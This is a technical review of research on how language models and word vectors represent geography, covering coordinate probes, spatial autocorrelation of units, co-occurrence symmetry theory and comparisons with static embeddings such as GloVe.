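Every model always got three questions wrong under Fulman and colleagues' scoring, which judged directions by comparing latitudes and longitudes. The shortest route over the Earth's surface starts out in a different direction. It starts out northwest from Rome to Philadelphia (about 301 degrees on the compass) and from Monaco to Chicago (about 305 degrees), and slightly north of east from Portland to Toronto. Each of these directions agrees with the models' most common answer, so those answers aren't clearly wrong, though the models probably didn't calculate a great-circle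 route. Without these three questions, the models still answered only 33% of the suspect questions correctly, compared with 87% of the others, so most of the difference remains.

The evidence comes from only a handful of questions, and repeating each one ten times doesn't make up for that. The suspect questions were also harder in another way, since their true directions were closer on average to due north, south, east or west. A wrong answer doesn't necessarily come from a state label, either. Reno is only about 2.7 degrees of longitude west of San Diego, so a map with errors of a few hundred kilometres could reverse their order even if it contained no states.

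GPT-4 sometimes printed the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto and still gave the direction that Fulman and colleagues count as wrong, so the errors don't show that location is missing from the model. Researchers could test whether activations have the same bias by checking whether activation distances between cities on opposite sides of a border are systematically too large compared with those between cities in the same state.

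### Spatial patterns in single units

Two newer studies look for geography in activations without training a coordinate decoder. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, measured spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. Their measure, Moran's I, takes one number for each place:

I = (N/W) Σ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

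Here xᵢ is the value at place i, x̄ is the average and N is the number of places. In the simplest version, wᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs, and W is the sum of these weights. For four towns in a row with the values 1, 1, 0 and 0, I is 0.33. If the values alternate as 1, 0, 1, 0, I is −1. Values with no spatial pattern give an I close to zero.

Moran's I is closely related to distance. If a unit has variance s², the average squared difference between neighbours is about 2s²(1 − I), compared with 2s² between random places. At I = 0.3, the unit therefore adds about 30% less to the squared distance between neighbours than between random places.

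De Sabbata and colleagues prompted Mistral-7B with 20,343 place names from the UK, Italy, and four US states around New York. At three layers, they averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt. Of the 12,288 units, 15% had a significant Moran's I of at least 0.3.

Part of this comes from the prompts, which included the region, as in "[placename], Wales". Neighbouring places usually have the same region in their prompts, so a unit that responds to the word "Wales" scores highly without any information about the town. Other patterns are harder to explain this way. For example, some units' values rose from northern to southern Italy, although the prompts named only the provinces.

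Many units responded to several unrelated areas, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that list. Each number, called a feature, is meant to stand for one recognizable thing. Their autoencoder turned the 4,096 entries of each activation into 32,768 features.

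One feature marked southern Italy and another Wales. A third was high around both Venice and Liverpool, for no obvious reason. A fourth was high for large cities such as New York, London and Milan. This last kind of feature has a clear meaning, but it would make the raw distance between faraway cities smaller.

De Sabbata and colleagues found that 99.53% of the autoencoder's features were zero for every place name. Of the about 154 active features, 67, or more than 40%, had a significant I of at least 0.3. Those 67 are only 0.2% of all features, which the researchers take as a sign that geographic information is sparse and diffuse, but this low percentage reflects the size of the autoencoder more than how much geography Mistral contains. The study covers only regions with plenty of text about them, so it can't show whether the patterns are weaker in Africa or Eastern Europe.

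### Clusters mapped back onto a city

Chu and colleagues also clustered activations in their study of Los Angeles and London. They laid a grid over each city, gave a model the location of each grid point and asked for a description. They took the activation just before each answer and sorted these into ten groups with k-means, which assigns each activation to the group with the closest average. They then coloured the grid points by group. The clustering did not use the coordinates, so compact patches on the map would mean that nearby locations have similar activations.

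Before further training, the three models that Chu and colleagues tested produced little more than faint horizontal and vertical bands. The inputs were coordinates written as text, and the researchers suggest that the bands simply reflect the digits. This doesn't show how the models would arrange neighbourhood names, because the prompts contained no names.

After training on the Airbnb descriptions, the result depended on how the model received the location. Coordinates as text gave fragmented patches, and gpt-oss-20b remained disorganized. A continuous encoding, in which nearby locations have similar input vectors, gave the most compact regions. Chu and colleagues see this as evidence that the models organize their geographic knowledge spatially, but the encoding already made neighbouring locations similar, so even a network that learned nothing about the city could produce compact regions.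 Clustering the input vectors would show how much the language model adds.

The version that used arbitrary grid-cell identifiers is more informative because the identifiers don't indicate which cells are neighbours. Its maps were mostly fragmented, but a few coherent regions appeared, mainly where the training descriptions were densest. In those areas the model must have learned from the descriptions that neighbouring cells are alike.

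## How word co-occurrence produces distance structure

Avery and colleagues found that, in artificial corpora, standard word-vector models could mostly redraw a map only if nearby cities appeared together more often than distant ones. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how this pattern produces a map. They derive the arrangement of word vectors from counts of how often words appear together, and compare the result for the 48 contiguous US states with trained word vectors, a text-embedding model and a language model.

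### From joint mentions to inner products

Let Pᵢ be how often state i appears in a text and Pᵢⱼ how often states i and j appear within a few words of each other. If writers mentioned the states independently, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Karkada and colleagues assume instead that

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ C(dᵢⱼ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two states and C is the same function for every pair. Dividing by PᵢPⱼ corrects for how common each name is, and after that only distance matters. Any two pairs of states that are equally far apart exceed the chance rate by the same factor. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because sliding a pair of places across the map leaves the factor unchanged.

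The rest follows in three steps.

1. Put the counts into a normalised co-occurrence matrix M, with entries Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ). An entry is 0 if two names appear together at the chance rate, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −1 if they do so a third as often. It always lies between −2 and 2, and for moderate ratios it is close to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ, which is pointwise mutual information.
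2. Find the eigenvectors of M and keep those with the largest eigenvalues. Multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue. The vector wᵢ for state i consists of the i-th entry of every eigenvector kept. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that training Word2Vec leads to approximately these vectors.
3. If the vectors have enough entries, their inner products reproduce the matrix, so wᵢ · wⱼ = Mᵢⱼ.

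An eigenvector together with its eigenvalue is called an eigenmode, or mode for short. The distances between the vectors follow from the inner products:

|wᵢ − wⱼ|² = Mᵢᵢ + Mⱼⱼ − 2Mᵢⱼ

Suppose that every state has the same value of M with itself and that two states are mentioned together less often the farther apart they are. Then the distance between two vectors increases with the distance on the map, and Spearman's coefficient between the two distance tables is exactly 1, so the raw distances reveal the geography without a probe.

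In real counts from Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the value of M for a month paired with itself did not follow the curve that fitted the other pairs. If these diagonal entries are all too high by κ, every squared distance increases by 2κ, so the pairs keep the same order but the distances become more alike. About half of the eigenvalues of M are also negative, which is impossible for a matrix of inner products between real vectors. Karkada and colleagues therefore use the absolute values of the eigenvalues and assume that the resulting matrix, like M, depends only on distance.

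### Classical MDS finds the slowest waves

For these vectors, the first step of classical MDS (squaring each distance and multiplying by −½) gives

−½|wᵢ − wⱼ|² = Mᵢⱼ − ½Mᵢᵢ − ½Mⱼⱼ

The second term on the right is constant along row i and the third is constant along column j, so double-centring removes both and leaves the centred version of M. The MDS map therefore plots the top eigenvectors of the centred co-occurrence matrix. A researcher could draw it from the counts without training any vectors.

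When the entries of a matrix depend only on distance, its eigenvectors are waves. For places spaced evenly around a ring, these are the sines and cosines that complete a whole number of cycles around it. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the longest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so MDS keeps them. Plotted against each other, the longest sine and cosine make a circle, which is how many models arrange the months. On a map of a country, one of the longest waves rises from one coast to the other and another rises from south to north. These waves approximate longitude and latitude and put the places in roughly the same order.

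The waves also distort the map. Suppose three towns lie on a straight road, with 1,000 km between neighbours, and each pair has an inner product of exp(−d/1000 km), where d is the distance between them. The inner product is 0.368 for neighbours and 0.135 for the two end towns. Classical MDS puts the towns at (0.66, 0.30), (0, −0.61) and (−0.66, 0.30), which turns the straight road into a V. The first axis gives the order of the towns along the road, while the second only separates the middle town from the ends.

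With more towns, the V becomes a horseshoe. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) derived the waves for points on a line whose similarity falls exponentially with distance. The waves are sines, and cosines shifted to average zero. Karkada and colleagues later derived the same forms for historical years.

The second axis of an MDS map of cities isn't always a second compass direction. In a region more than about twice as long as it is wide, such as Chile, the second-slowest wave also runs along the length. The map would then show a bent line instead of latitude and longitude, even if the co-occurrences followed distance perfectly. The direction across the region's width would appear on a later axis, where a coordinate probe could still find it.

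### The 48 states

The states are not evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues couldn't derive their waves exactly. They assumed a curve, M = 10 exp(−d/20), where d is the distance in degrees between the centres of two states, and computed the eigenvectors numerically. Twenty degrees is about 2,200 km. They chose both numbers by eye and report that other choices give similar modes. The 10 is unrealistic, since no entry of M can exceed 2, but multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change its eigenvectors. (The formula for d multiplies the squared difference in longitude by 0.78, the length of a degree of longitude relative to a degree of latitude. The 0.78 should be squared as well, so east–west distances come out about 13% too long.)

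They compared these modes with those of three kinds of trained vectors. The first were word vectors trained on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The others came from EmbeddingGemma, a Google text-embedding model with 308 million parameters, and Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Both models received the phrase "The location of the US state" followed by a state's name.

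Each mode assigns one number to each state, so it can be shown as a coloured map. In all three cases the top modes varied slowly across the country, much as in the theoretical model. Word vectors with fewer dimensions showed the geography more faithfully. Karkada and colleagues call the agreement good, but they judged it by looking at the maps and report no score.

Karkada and colleagues left out the first mode of Gemma 2 2B because it responded strongly to states whose names have two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia. Ten of the 48 states have two-word names. This mode contributes more than any other to the raw distances, so the first axis of an MDS map of these activations would probably show name length. The inner-product tables for all three kinds of vectors also contained other non-geographic signals, although they consider geography the dominant signal.

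The states also provide only indirect evidence for the assumption that M depends only on distance. Karkada and colleagues plotted M against the time between each pair for months and years and found that an exponential curve fitted well, but they show no such plot for states. Region labels can also produce slow modes. Suppose four states lie in a row, the first two in a western region and the last two in an eastern one, and M is 1 for a state with itself, 0.6 within a region and 0.2 between regions. After centring, the largest mode is (1, 1, −1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 1.2, compared with 0.4 for the other two. On a coloured map, this mode would look like slow variation from west to east, although M does not depend on distance within or between the regions. Plotting M against distance separately for pairs within a region and pairs across regions would show which explanation fits better.

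*Onomastics 2.0* (2013) comes somewhat closer to directly testing whether co-occurrence reflects the distance between cities. It measured how similar two city names were in a network of names that appear together on Wikipedia, sorted the pairs into 1,000 groups by similarity, and found a "strikingly high correlation" with the average geographic distance in each group. Averaging hides the variation among individual pairs, so the result doesn't show that distance determines co-occurrence for each pair. The same analysis of Twitter found no significant correlation, so the pattern depends on the kind of text.

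Some items break the symmetry even in Wikipedia. The curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss events from those years. Capitals and famous rival cities may distort a map of places in a similar way.

### Reading coordinates from waves

A linear probe can build a coordinate by adding up waves. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on its error for places on a regular grid in D dimensions. They assume that the grid wraps around at the edges and that slower waves have larger eigenvalues. With r components, the squared error of the best probe, as a share of the variance of the coordinates, satisfies

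ε² ≤ (6/π²) / ((r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2)

in the limit of many places. V is the volume of a unit sphere in D dimensions, which is π for a flat map. Since ε² is 1 − R², the bound guarantees an R² of at least 0.51 with 12 components, 0.88 with 100 and 0.96 with 1,000.

For large r, the bound on ε² falls as r^(−1/D). Halving the squared error therefore takes four times as many components on a map and twice as many on a timeline. The decline is slow because smooth waves are poor at reproducing jumps. The grid wraps around, so each coordinate jumps from its highest to its lowest value at the edge, as longitude does at the date line. A similar pattern appeared in Llama-2, where R² rose much more slowly than the rank correlation as Gurnee and Tegmark added components.

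The bound applies to the places the probe is trained on. Karkada and colleagues tested held-out items using the years from 1900 to 2020, with 60 for training and 60 for testing. The training error nearly vanished once the probe had 60 components, but the test error peaked there. A ridge penalty removed the peak.

The bound depends only on the order of the eigenvalues, not their size, whereas a squared distance weights each wave in proportion to its eigenvalue. Probes and distances can therefore give conflicting results, as in the four-city example with the ports, even though these vectors contain only geography.

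### Why long distances look alike

Suppose, for illustration, that every city has a vector of length one, and that the inner product of the vectors for two cities d kilometres apart is exp(−d/1000). The distance between the two vectors is then √(2 − 2exp(−d/1000)).

| Distance on the Earth (km) | Inner product | Distance between vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.819 | 0.60 |
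| 1,000 | 0.368 | 1.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.135 | 1.32 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 1.41 |

Vector distances always rank city pairs correctly by geographic distance, but beyond about 5,000 km they are almost constant. The vectors of two unrelated cities are already nearly at right angles, so moving the cities farther apart can't change the angle much.

A little noise scrambles the order of long distances. If each vector distance has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, less than 1% of the largest values, a pair 10,000 km apart appears closer than a pair 5,000 km apart in about 37% of comparisons. This is not far from the 50% expected by chance. Pairs 100 and 200 km apart almost never switch order. Lin and Kriegeskorte's hypothesis about near neighbours would hold for a model like this.

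Saturation also lowers linear scores even without noise. Decoupes and colleagues regressed great-circle distance against cosine distance, which in this illustration is 1 − exp(−d/1000). If the pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 10,000 km, R² would be 0.48, although Spearman's coefficient would be 1. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using rank correlations, but the countries they studied were spread around the world, so many of their comparisons were between two long distances, where noise matters most. Saturation could explain part of their average τ of 0.2, though nobody has measured how much.

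The effect depends on the size of the region relative to the distance over which co-occurrence falls off. With the 2,200 km falloff distance in Karkada and colleagues' model of the states, vector distances would increase from 1.09 at 2,000 km to 1.29 at 4,000 km, which is still a usable difference. A comparison within one country or continent can therefore work even when a worldwide comparison fails.

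### Measuring along the surface

One way around saturation is to measure distances along the curved surface on which the vectors lie, instead of straight through the space. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, set out when this recovers the original distances. They treat a concept such as colour or time as a set of values with distances between them, and make two assumptions:

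- Each value corresponds to exactly one direction in the model's space, and the direction changes continuously with the value.
- For values that are close together, the cosine similarity is a smooth function g of the squared distance between them, and it decreases as the distance grows from zero. Values far apart can have any similarity.

The length of any path along the surface is then provably √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the corresponding path between the original values. The shortest routes along the surface therefore match the shortest routes on the map, with all lengths scaled by the same factor.

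If the exponential curve above is replaced with exp(−½(d/1000)²), which is smooth at zero, the straight-line distance between the vectors of two cities 5,000 km apart is 1.41, the same as for cities 10,000 km apart. But if there is a city every 100 km along the way, each step between neighboring cities has a length of 0.0999, and the fifty steps add up to 4.99. The length of this path is almost exactly one unit per 1,000 km, so it can be used to tell long distances apart.

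The exponential curve violates the second assumption because its similarity has a sharp peak at zero distance. Over 1,000 km, the distances between successive vectors add up to 4.4 in ten steps of 100 km, but 8.9 in forty steps of 25 km, and finer steps would increase the total without limit. In practice, vectors with a limited number of modes contain only the slower waves, which form a smooth surface.

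Modell and colleagues tested their theory on colours, years and dates, but not on places. They estimated path lengths by linking each vector to its nearest neighbours and adding up the steps along the shortest route. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, the vectors lay along a curve in almost perfect chronological order, with a Kendall's τ of 0.97. However, path lengths were not proportional to the number of years between vectors, because recent years were farther apart. When they replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when GPT-2 was released, the path lengths and the distances on this new scale correlated at 0.99. They chose the scale after seeing the stretching, so the high correlation partly reflects fitting the scale to the data.

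In an OpenAI text-embedding model, path lengths between calendar dates correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them. Cosine similarities between dates far apart didn't follow the calendar, so local distances contained information that long ones did not.

The method should be tried on cities, but it has weaknesses. One false link between distant cities, such as two that share a name, creates a shortcut that affects many routes. Modell and colleagues note that they often have to remove such links by hand. Oceans are also a problem because a route from Lisbon to New York has few cities along the way, so it must cross most of the gap in one long step, which may already be saturated. Modell and colleagues also usually had to reduce the vectors to a few principal components before the distances matched, which could discard some of the geography.

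### When two places never appear together

The explanation so far relies on how often places appear together. Karkada and colleagues show that vectors for the months form a circle even without data on how often months appear together. They took a Wikipedia co-occurrence matrix for 25,000 words and set every entry for a pair of months to zero, the value for words that appear together only as often as chance predicts. They then built 1,000-dimensional vectors from the edited matrix. The months, excluding the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the deleted values.

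Other words supplied the missing information. "Ski", for instance, appears more often with "December" than with "August". Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, and the error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of seasonal words. When Karkada and colleagues instead used the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

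Compressing word vectors to a few strong modes fills in missing entries of M, as a small invented example shows. Suppose two cities, A and B, and ten other words, such as the names of a river and a local newspaper, all belong to one region, and every entry of M among these twelve words is 1. If the four entries for A and B with each other and with themselves are set to zero, the strongest mode of the edited matrix still gives A and B an inner product of 0.75. This value would be 0.33 with only one other word and 0.96 with a hundred, because the four zeroed entries matter less when more words share the region.

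Both this result and the conclusion of Avery and colleagues that standard models need direct co-occurrences are consistent with the idea that a map needs some words whose use varies with location, whether or not they are other city names. The two results seem to conflict because the artificial corpora that Avery and colleagues used had no other words tied to location. The cities in those corpora were like the months when only number words were available.

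Karkada and colleagues suggest that the same robustness applies to geography, but they tested it only for months. The suggestion is plausible because ordinary text contains many words tied to places, but the map these words produce could be coarse. If the most helpful words are names of states and countries, they would put Lyon and Marseille in France without indicating which is farther north. Deleting all city-city entries from a Wikipedia co-occurrence matrix and then measuring how well the cities within each country are ordered would show how much detail remains.

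### Spheres and language models

The proofs for flat, regular grids don't cover a worldwide sample of cities. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including that of a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two points, the modes are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. They come in blocks of three, five, seven and so on. The three in the first block are the coordinates x, y and z, so together they form a globe like the one that jacob_drori's probes found in Llama-3.

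If the first block is the strongest, classical MDS in three dimensions would show this globe directly. Two-dimensional MDS would drop one of three equally important axes, so opposite sides of the globe would overlap. This result assumes that the points are spread evenly over the sphere, but cities are spread unevenly.

Storan and colleagues tested the theory on the night sky. They used activations that other researchers had collected from Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, for 188 stars and constellations. They grouped all pairs by angular separation into 10-degree bins and averaged the inner products in each bin. These averages explained 49% of the variation in the inner products. The first three harmonics also closely matched three of the model's directions, with an average cosine of 0.92 per object, compared with 0.12 after shuffling. But the model's largest component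 mostly separated stars from constellations, much as Gemma's first mode separated long names from short ones.

They found a weaker version of the same sphere in the word counts of four stargazing guides, with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. Some agreement was expected, because they had chosen these guides from 24 astronomy books for having co-occurrence that correlated with position in the sky. A much larger sample of Wikipedia showed no such correlation, since most of the words had other meanings there.

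The proofs concern word vectors, so for language models the theory remains an analogy supported by similar results. A language model can also adjust a word's representation to its context, which word vectors can't do. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the month names alone, "May" stayed off the circle in every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is", it moved towards its proper place through successive layers. Ambiguous place names such as "Georgia" and "Perth" may also need context before their distances to other places mean anything.

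## How much of the geography word vectors already contain

If counts of joint mentions can produce a map, ordinary word vectors may already contain some of the information that a probe reads from Llama-2. Barenholtz measured how much by repeating Gurnee and Tegmark's coordinate probes on static word embeddings, using the same 39,585 places, training and test split, and ridge regression method. The study is a single-author preprint, last revised in October 2026. The revision drops an analysis of 272 cities that appeared in an earlier version, so the results cover lakes, buildings and railway stations as well as cities.

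### The same probe on older vectors

Barenholtz represented each place by averaging the vectors for the words in its name, so "Caspian Sea" lies halfway between "Caspian" and "Sea". He used GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, which had vectors for at least one word in 85% to 92% of the names. The table compares representations on the 6,690 test places that GloVe covers. Within-country r measures how well a probe orders places inside a country.

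| Representation | R², latitude | R², longitude | Within-country r, latitude | Within-country r, longitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Llama-2-7B, input vectors only | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Country known, nothing else | 0.96 | 0.97 | – | – |

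GloVe reaches more than half of Llama-2's R², but its squared error is about four times as large. GloVe is also not the strongest simple baseline, since Garg got an R² of 0.61 for the world from letter sequences alone.

The third row shows scores for the average of the vectors that Llama-2 looks up for a name's tokens, before any layer has processed them. These averages score about as well as static word vectors, so the rise to 0.88 must come from the layers. Llama-2's vectors have more dimensions than the word vectors, but that doesn't explain the rise, because they still score 0.86 and 0.87 when reduced to the same size with 300 principal components.

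To see what a probe could be using in GloVe vectors, Barenholtz took 15,923 frequent words and correlated each word's similarity to the place names with the places' latitude and longitude. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", western places to American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue", and southern places to words such as "mozambican" and "dengue". The strongest correlations were about 0.45. These words indicate only broad regions, so a spelling like "centred" can't help much in deciding which of two English towns is farther east.

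He also removed the directions spanned by groups of words. Removing those for 68 country names lowered R² by 0.095 for latitude and 0.091 for longitude, compared with 0.032 and 0.055 for matched random words, but most of the signal remained. Removing those for compass words lowered R² no more than removing those for random words, so the probe doesn't rely on the words Gatti and colleagues used to build their scores.

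### Knowing only the country

The last row of the table shows the country oracle, which assigns every place its country's average location. It beats Llama-2 by a wide margin because 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% of the variance in longitude lies between countries. Within-country r removes this advantage by correlating the true and predicted coordinates after subtracting each country's averages.

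Llama-2's correlation of 0.35 for latitude is low. If the remainders followed a normal distribution, Llama-2's probe would order two places in the same country correctly from north to south about 61% of the time, and from east to west about 57% of the time. GloVe's probe would be right 52% of the time for both, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The correlation pools all countries and measures deviations in degrees, so large countries such as Russia and the United States probably influence it most.

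Errors within countries also lower accuracy substantially. When Barenholtz replaced each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, even though this discards all ordering within countries. For latitude, the original predictions left 12% of the variance unexplained, with about 9 percentage points coming from errors within countries and roughly 3 from countries in the wrong position. The replacement reduced the within-country part to 4 points, leaving 7% unexplained.

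Within continents, the transformers look much better than GloVe, with an r of 0.80 for Llama-2's latitudes against 0.33 for GloVe's. But the oracle reaches 0.92 on this measure, so knowing each place's country would be enough to produce Llama-2's score.

### Vectors for places instead of names

An average of word vectors doesn't distinguish one Perth from another. Barenholtz therefore tried entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, a toolkit that learns one vector for each Wikipedia article as well as one for each word. Entity vectors exist for 5,984 of the test places.

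| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country r, latitude / longitude | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 |

Entity vectors do as well on R² as Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, but Pythia's median error is half as large. This is possible because a few very bad predictions dominate R² but hardly affect the median. Pythia probably locates most places better than the entity vectors do but gets some badly wrong, for instance by confusing two places with the same name, which can't happen with entity vectors because each is fixed to the right place.

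Llama-2 does better on every measure, and its predictions are much more precise. Half of them fall within 758 km of the true location, less than a third of the corresponding distance for the entity vectors.

The entity vectors also had advantages that the language models did not. They start from the identity of the place, which Llama-2 has to infer from its name, and both the vectors and the places come from Wikipedia. The toolkit described in *Wikipedia2Vec* (2018) trains on the words in the text, on the words around links to an article, and on the network of links between articles. An article about a village often links to its district and to neighbouring villages, so the vectors may contain geography that the text around the village's name would not supply. Barenholtz calls the vectors an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once the right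 place is supplied. He says they should not be read as a fair competitor to the transformer.

Places with an entity vector are easier for every representation. Llama-2 scores only 0.70 and 0.71 on the 695 test places without one, so the second table overstates how well every model in it does on places in general.

### Taking the country out of the activations

A probe could score similarly on Llama-2 and on word vectors while reading different information from each. Barenholtz tested this by predicting Llama-2's activations from the word vectors and removing the predicted part. That part made up a third or less of the activations' variance, but removing it lowered the probe's R² on Llama-2 from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing an equal share of variance along random directions barely changed R².

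The shared part could be little more than country identity, which both kinds of vector contain. So he also removed from the activations everything that a linear regression could predict from the country, which in effect subtracts one vector from all the French places, another from all the Japanese places, and so on. This removed between a fifth and a quarter of the variance, and R² dropped to 0.01 or below for both language models.

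A perfect map would show the same drop, so the drop doesn't show that the models encode only countries. In the earlier example of two countries on one road, the cities are at kilometres 0, 1 and 2 and at 100, 101 and 102. If each activation were the city's exact position, subtracting the country averages would leave −1, 0 and 1 in both countries. The best probe on these numbers would have an R² of 0.0003, although it would order the cities within each country perfectly. For the real places, R² after the subtraction could hardly have exceeded 0.04 for latitude or 0.03 for longitude, however accurately the model encoded their locations.

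Barenholtz then trained a new probe on the activations with the differences between countries removed. The within-country r was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude with Llama-2, and 0.47 and 0.49 with Pythia, much higher than before the removal. The likely reason is that fitting a worldwide probe mainly produces weights that tell countries apart, and those weights also scatter the places inside each country. Once the differences between countries are gone, a probe can improve only by ordering places within them. Under the same normal assumption as before, an r of 0.55 means the probe puts 69% of pairs in the right order.

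The activations therefore contain more local geography than one would infer from the figures of 0.35 and 0.23. This weakens the claim that every representation orders places poorly within countries. The worldwide probe orders them poorly, but a linear readout can do better.

Static word vectors also contain some of this within-country order. When he also removed what they could predict beyond country membership, Llama-2's values fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after removing random directions with the same variance. So a fair amount of the within-country order is not linearly predictable from static vectors, at least not from averages that ignore word order.

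### Whole continents left out

Gurnee and Tegmark had left out one country at a time and found that the probe usually placed that country in the right direction. Barenholtz left out whole continents instead. The table gives the median error in degrees of latitude and longitude.

| Continent left out | GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 17.5 / 25.8 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
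| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 18.9 / 142.3 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 9.0 / 63.2 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 39.7 / 26.0 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 45.4 / 181.0 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
| R², all continents together | −0.52 / −0.89 | −0.31 / −0.74 | −0.22 / −0.64 |

With a random split, Llama-2's median errors on the same places are 3 and 8 degrees. With continents left out, every representation does worse than always predicting the average location of all the places. The entity vectors come closest to matching that baseline for latitude, at −0.03, but score −0.68 for longitude.

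An R² of zero is a demanding standard here, because it is measured against the average location of all five continents, including the one the probe has never seen. A probe that learned nothing would guess the average of the four training continents. If the five continents were equally large and each were a single point, its R² would be 1 − 1.25², or −0.56. This benchmark is rough because the real continents differ in size and have some width, but it suggests that Llama-2 transfers a little information about latitude and almost none about longitude.

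The error for Oceania arises partly because the score treats longitude as a plain number. Pythia's median longitude error there is 181 degrees, although no two places on Earth are more than 180 degrees of longitude apart. Many places in Oceania may also be associated with words similar to those for British and American places, and a probe that predicts location from those words would put them too far west.

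Neither the errors nor R² shows whether the places kept their positions relative to one another. Testing that would require comparing distances within each continent.

### What this means for distances between places

Barenholtz did not correlate distance tables, so the consequences for RSA are inferred from his probe results. Since country averages account for 96% to 97% of the variance in the coordinates, they account for the same share of the total squared distance between places on a flat map of latitude and longitude. The real places therefore resemble the two-country example, in which a country label alone gave an almost perfect correlation.

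With many countries, unrelated country labels would no longer be enough to produce a high correlation. The model would also have to place neighbouring countries closer together than remote ones. Shared languages, currencies and institutions could produce this pattern, so a high global correlation may reflect only country and region.

The share of variance that the country explains also indicates how much closer places in the same country would be in raw distance. If that share is 20% to 25% and activations vary about equally within every country, the squared distance between two places in the same country would be, on average, 20% to 25% smaller than between two places picked at random.

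Pairs within a country are the harder test. They need no correction for country, because subtracting the same vector from Lyon and Marseille leaves the difference between them unchanged. The values of 0.55 and 0.53 suggest that Llama-2 encodes some information about location within countries. But those values come from a trained probe, and differences unrelated to location may still obscure that information in raw distances.

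Barenholtz recommends reporting every decoding result next to the result for static embeddings on the same items, and explaining whether the model's advantage is a finer sorting of the same kind or a different kind of structure. The same comparison is easy to make for distances, since a researcher who reports a τ for Llama-2 can compute the same τ for GloVe, both over all pairs and within countries.

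### Does it count as a world model?

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark presented their result as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics. They claimed that the representations are "basic ingredients" of a world model and do not form "a dynamic causal world model in their own right", though many readers took them to be claiming more.

Marcus replied that correlations with what people write about cities are "no substitute for a map". He pointed out that Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes. He also doubted that large models did this any better than older techniques. In the new comparison, however, Llama-2 clearly outperforms every static embedding. This doesn't answer his main objection, because it shows only that Llama-2's correlations are more accurate.

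Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding and success on held-out places don't establish that a language model has an internal model of the world, but he doesn't claim that language models lack one. Llama-2's advantage could come from a more refined encoding of word associations or from something else, and his comparisons can't fully separate the two. The largest transformer he tested has 7 billion parameters, so a bigger one might do better within countries or on unseen continents.

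Another response is that a representation can be both a product of text statistics and a map. In 2024, in the comments under jacob_drori's post about the globe in Llama-3, gabrielrecc suspected that simple associations between nearby place names would give something similar. Gwern noted that people could draw opposite conclusions from this argument. Someone who is sure that word vectors contain no world model will conclude that the same evidence can't demonstrate one in a language model, while someone who accepts the evidence can conclude that word vectors already contain a crude one. whestler argued that predicting text well requires compressing it into something that resembles the world it describes, because the text depends on that world.

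A representation learned from word statistics can still be a map, just as a surveyor's map drawn from a table of distances is still a map. But its resemblance to real geography may also be a by-product that the model never uses as a map.

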